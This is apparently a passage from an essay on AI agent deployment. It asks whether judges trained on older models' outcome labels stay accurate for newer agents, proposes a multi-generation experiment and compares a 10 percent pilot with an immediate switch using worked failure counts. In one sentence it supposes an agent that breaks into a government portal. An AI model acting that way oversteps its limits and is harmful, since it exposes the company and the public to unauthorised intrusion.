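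METR's November update gives reason not to take general judgement for granted. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. These tests didn't involve judges trained on outcomes, so they don't show whether such training would have helped.

One experiment could separate the three views. Researchers would train copies of the same model as judges, each on an equal number of labels from a different generation of a system, covering five or six successive generations. They would then test every judge on the newest generation's work. If labels expire, accuracy should fall steadily with the age of the labels until it reaches that of an untrained judge. If judgement carries over, accuracy should stay nearly level. If the lag is constant, repeating the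 experiment a year later should show the same loss of accuracy at each label age. The shelf-life study is the closest published result, but it covers only two generations, which is too few to show the shape of the decline.

Which view is better may also depend on how the labels are used. Current evidence makes it reasonable to train a judge on labels that are one or two doublings old. But it doesn't justify reporting the failure rate in those labels as the current agent's, even with a correction for lag, until some of the current agent's outcomes have confirmed that rate.

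### Slowing deployment until outcomes arrive

A company can learn a new agent's outcomes only by using the agent. If it wants to see those outcomes before relying on the agent, the realistic option is a pilot, in which the new agent does a small share of the work while the old one does the rest.

Suppose the company makes 1,000 changes a day, and the old agent causes 10 failures a day. The new agent would cause either 5 or 20. If the company pilots the new agent on 10 percent of the work, then after 100 days it has 90-day outcomes for the 1,000 changes the agent made in the first 10 days. It can expect about 5 failures among them if the new agent is better and 20 if it is worse, which is usually enough to tell the difference.

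| | Immediate switch | Pilot with 10% of the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New agent is better | no avoidable failures | 450 avoidable failures |
| New agent is worse | 1,000 avoidable failures | 100 avoidable failures |

Over the 100 days, the pilot causes fewer avoidable failures on average if the new agent has more than a one-in-three chance of being worse. Early signals such as failed tests would reveal some bad agents sooner, which favours switching immediately. The severity of failures can favour the pilot, because a simple count doesn't capture the harm done by an agent that breaks into a government portal.

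The loss from caution recurs with every replacement. A company that always runs a 100-day pilot does most of its work with agents that are about one doubling behind. It also goes without the better agent's speed and new abilities, which this example doesn't include.

Keeping each agent longer gives the company more time to use its outcomes, and the company can still replace one early when a new agent is much better. With a 90-day delay, replacing agents every eight months instead of every four raises the share of time that the company has complete outcomes for its current agent from about a quarter to more than 60 percent.

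A slowdown across the industry would have a similar effect. If the doubling time rose from four months to eight, a 90-day label would be 0.37 doublings old instead of 0.74, the same as if the delay were cut to 45 days. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown in response to security risks. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.
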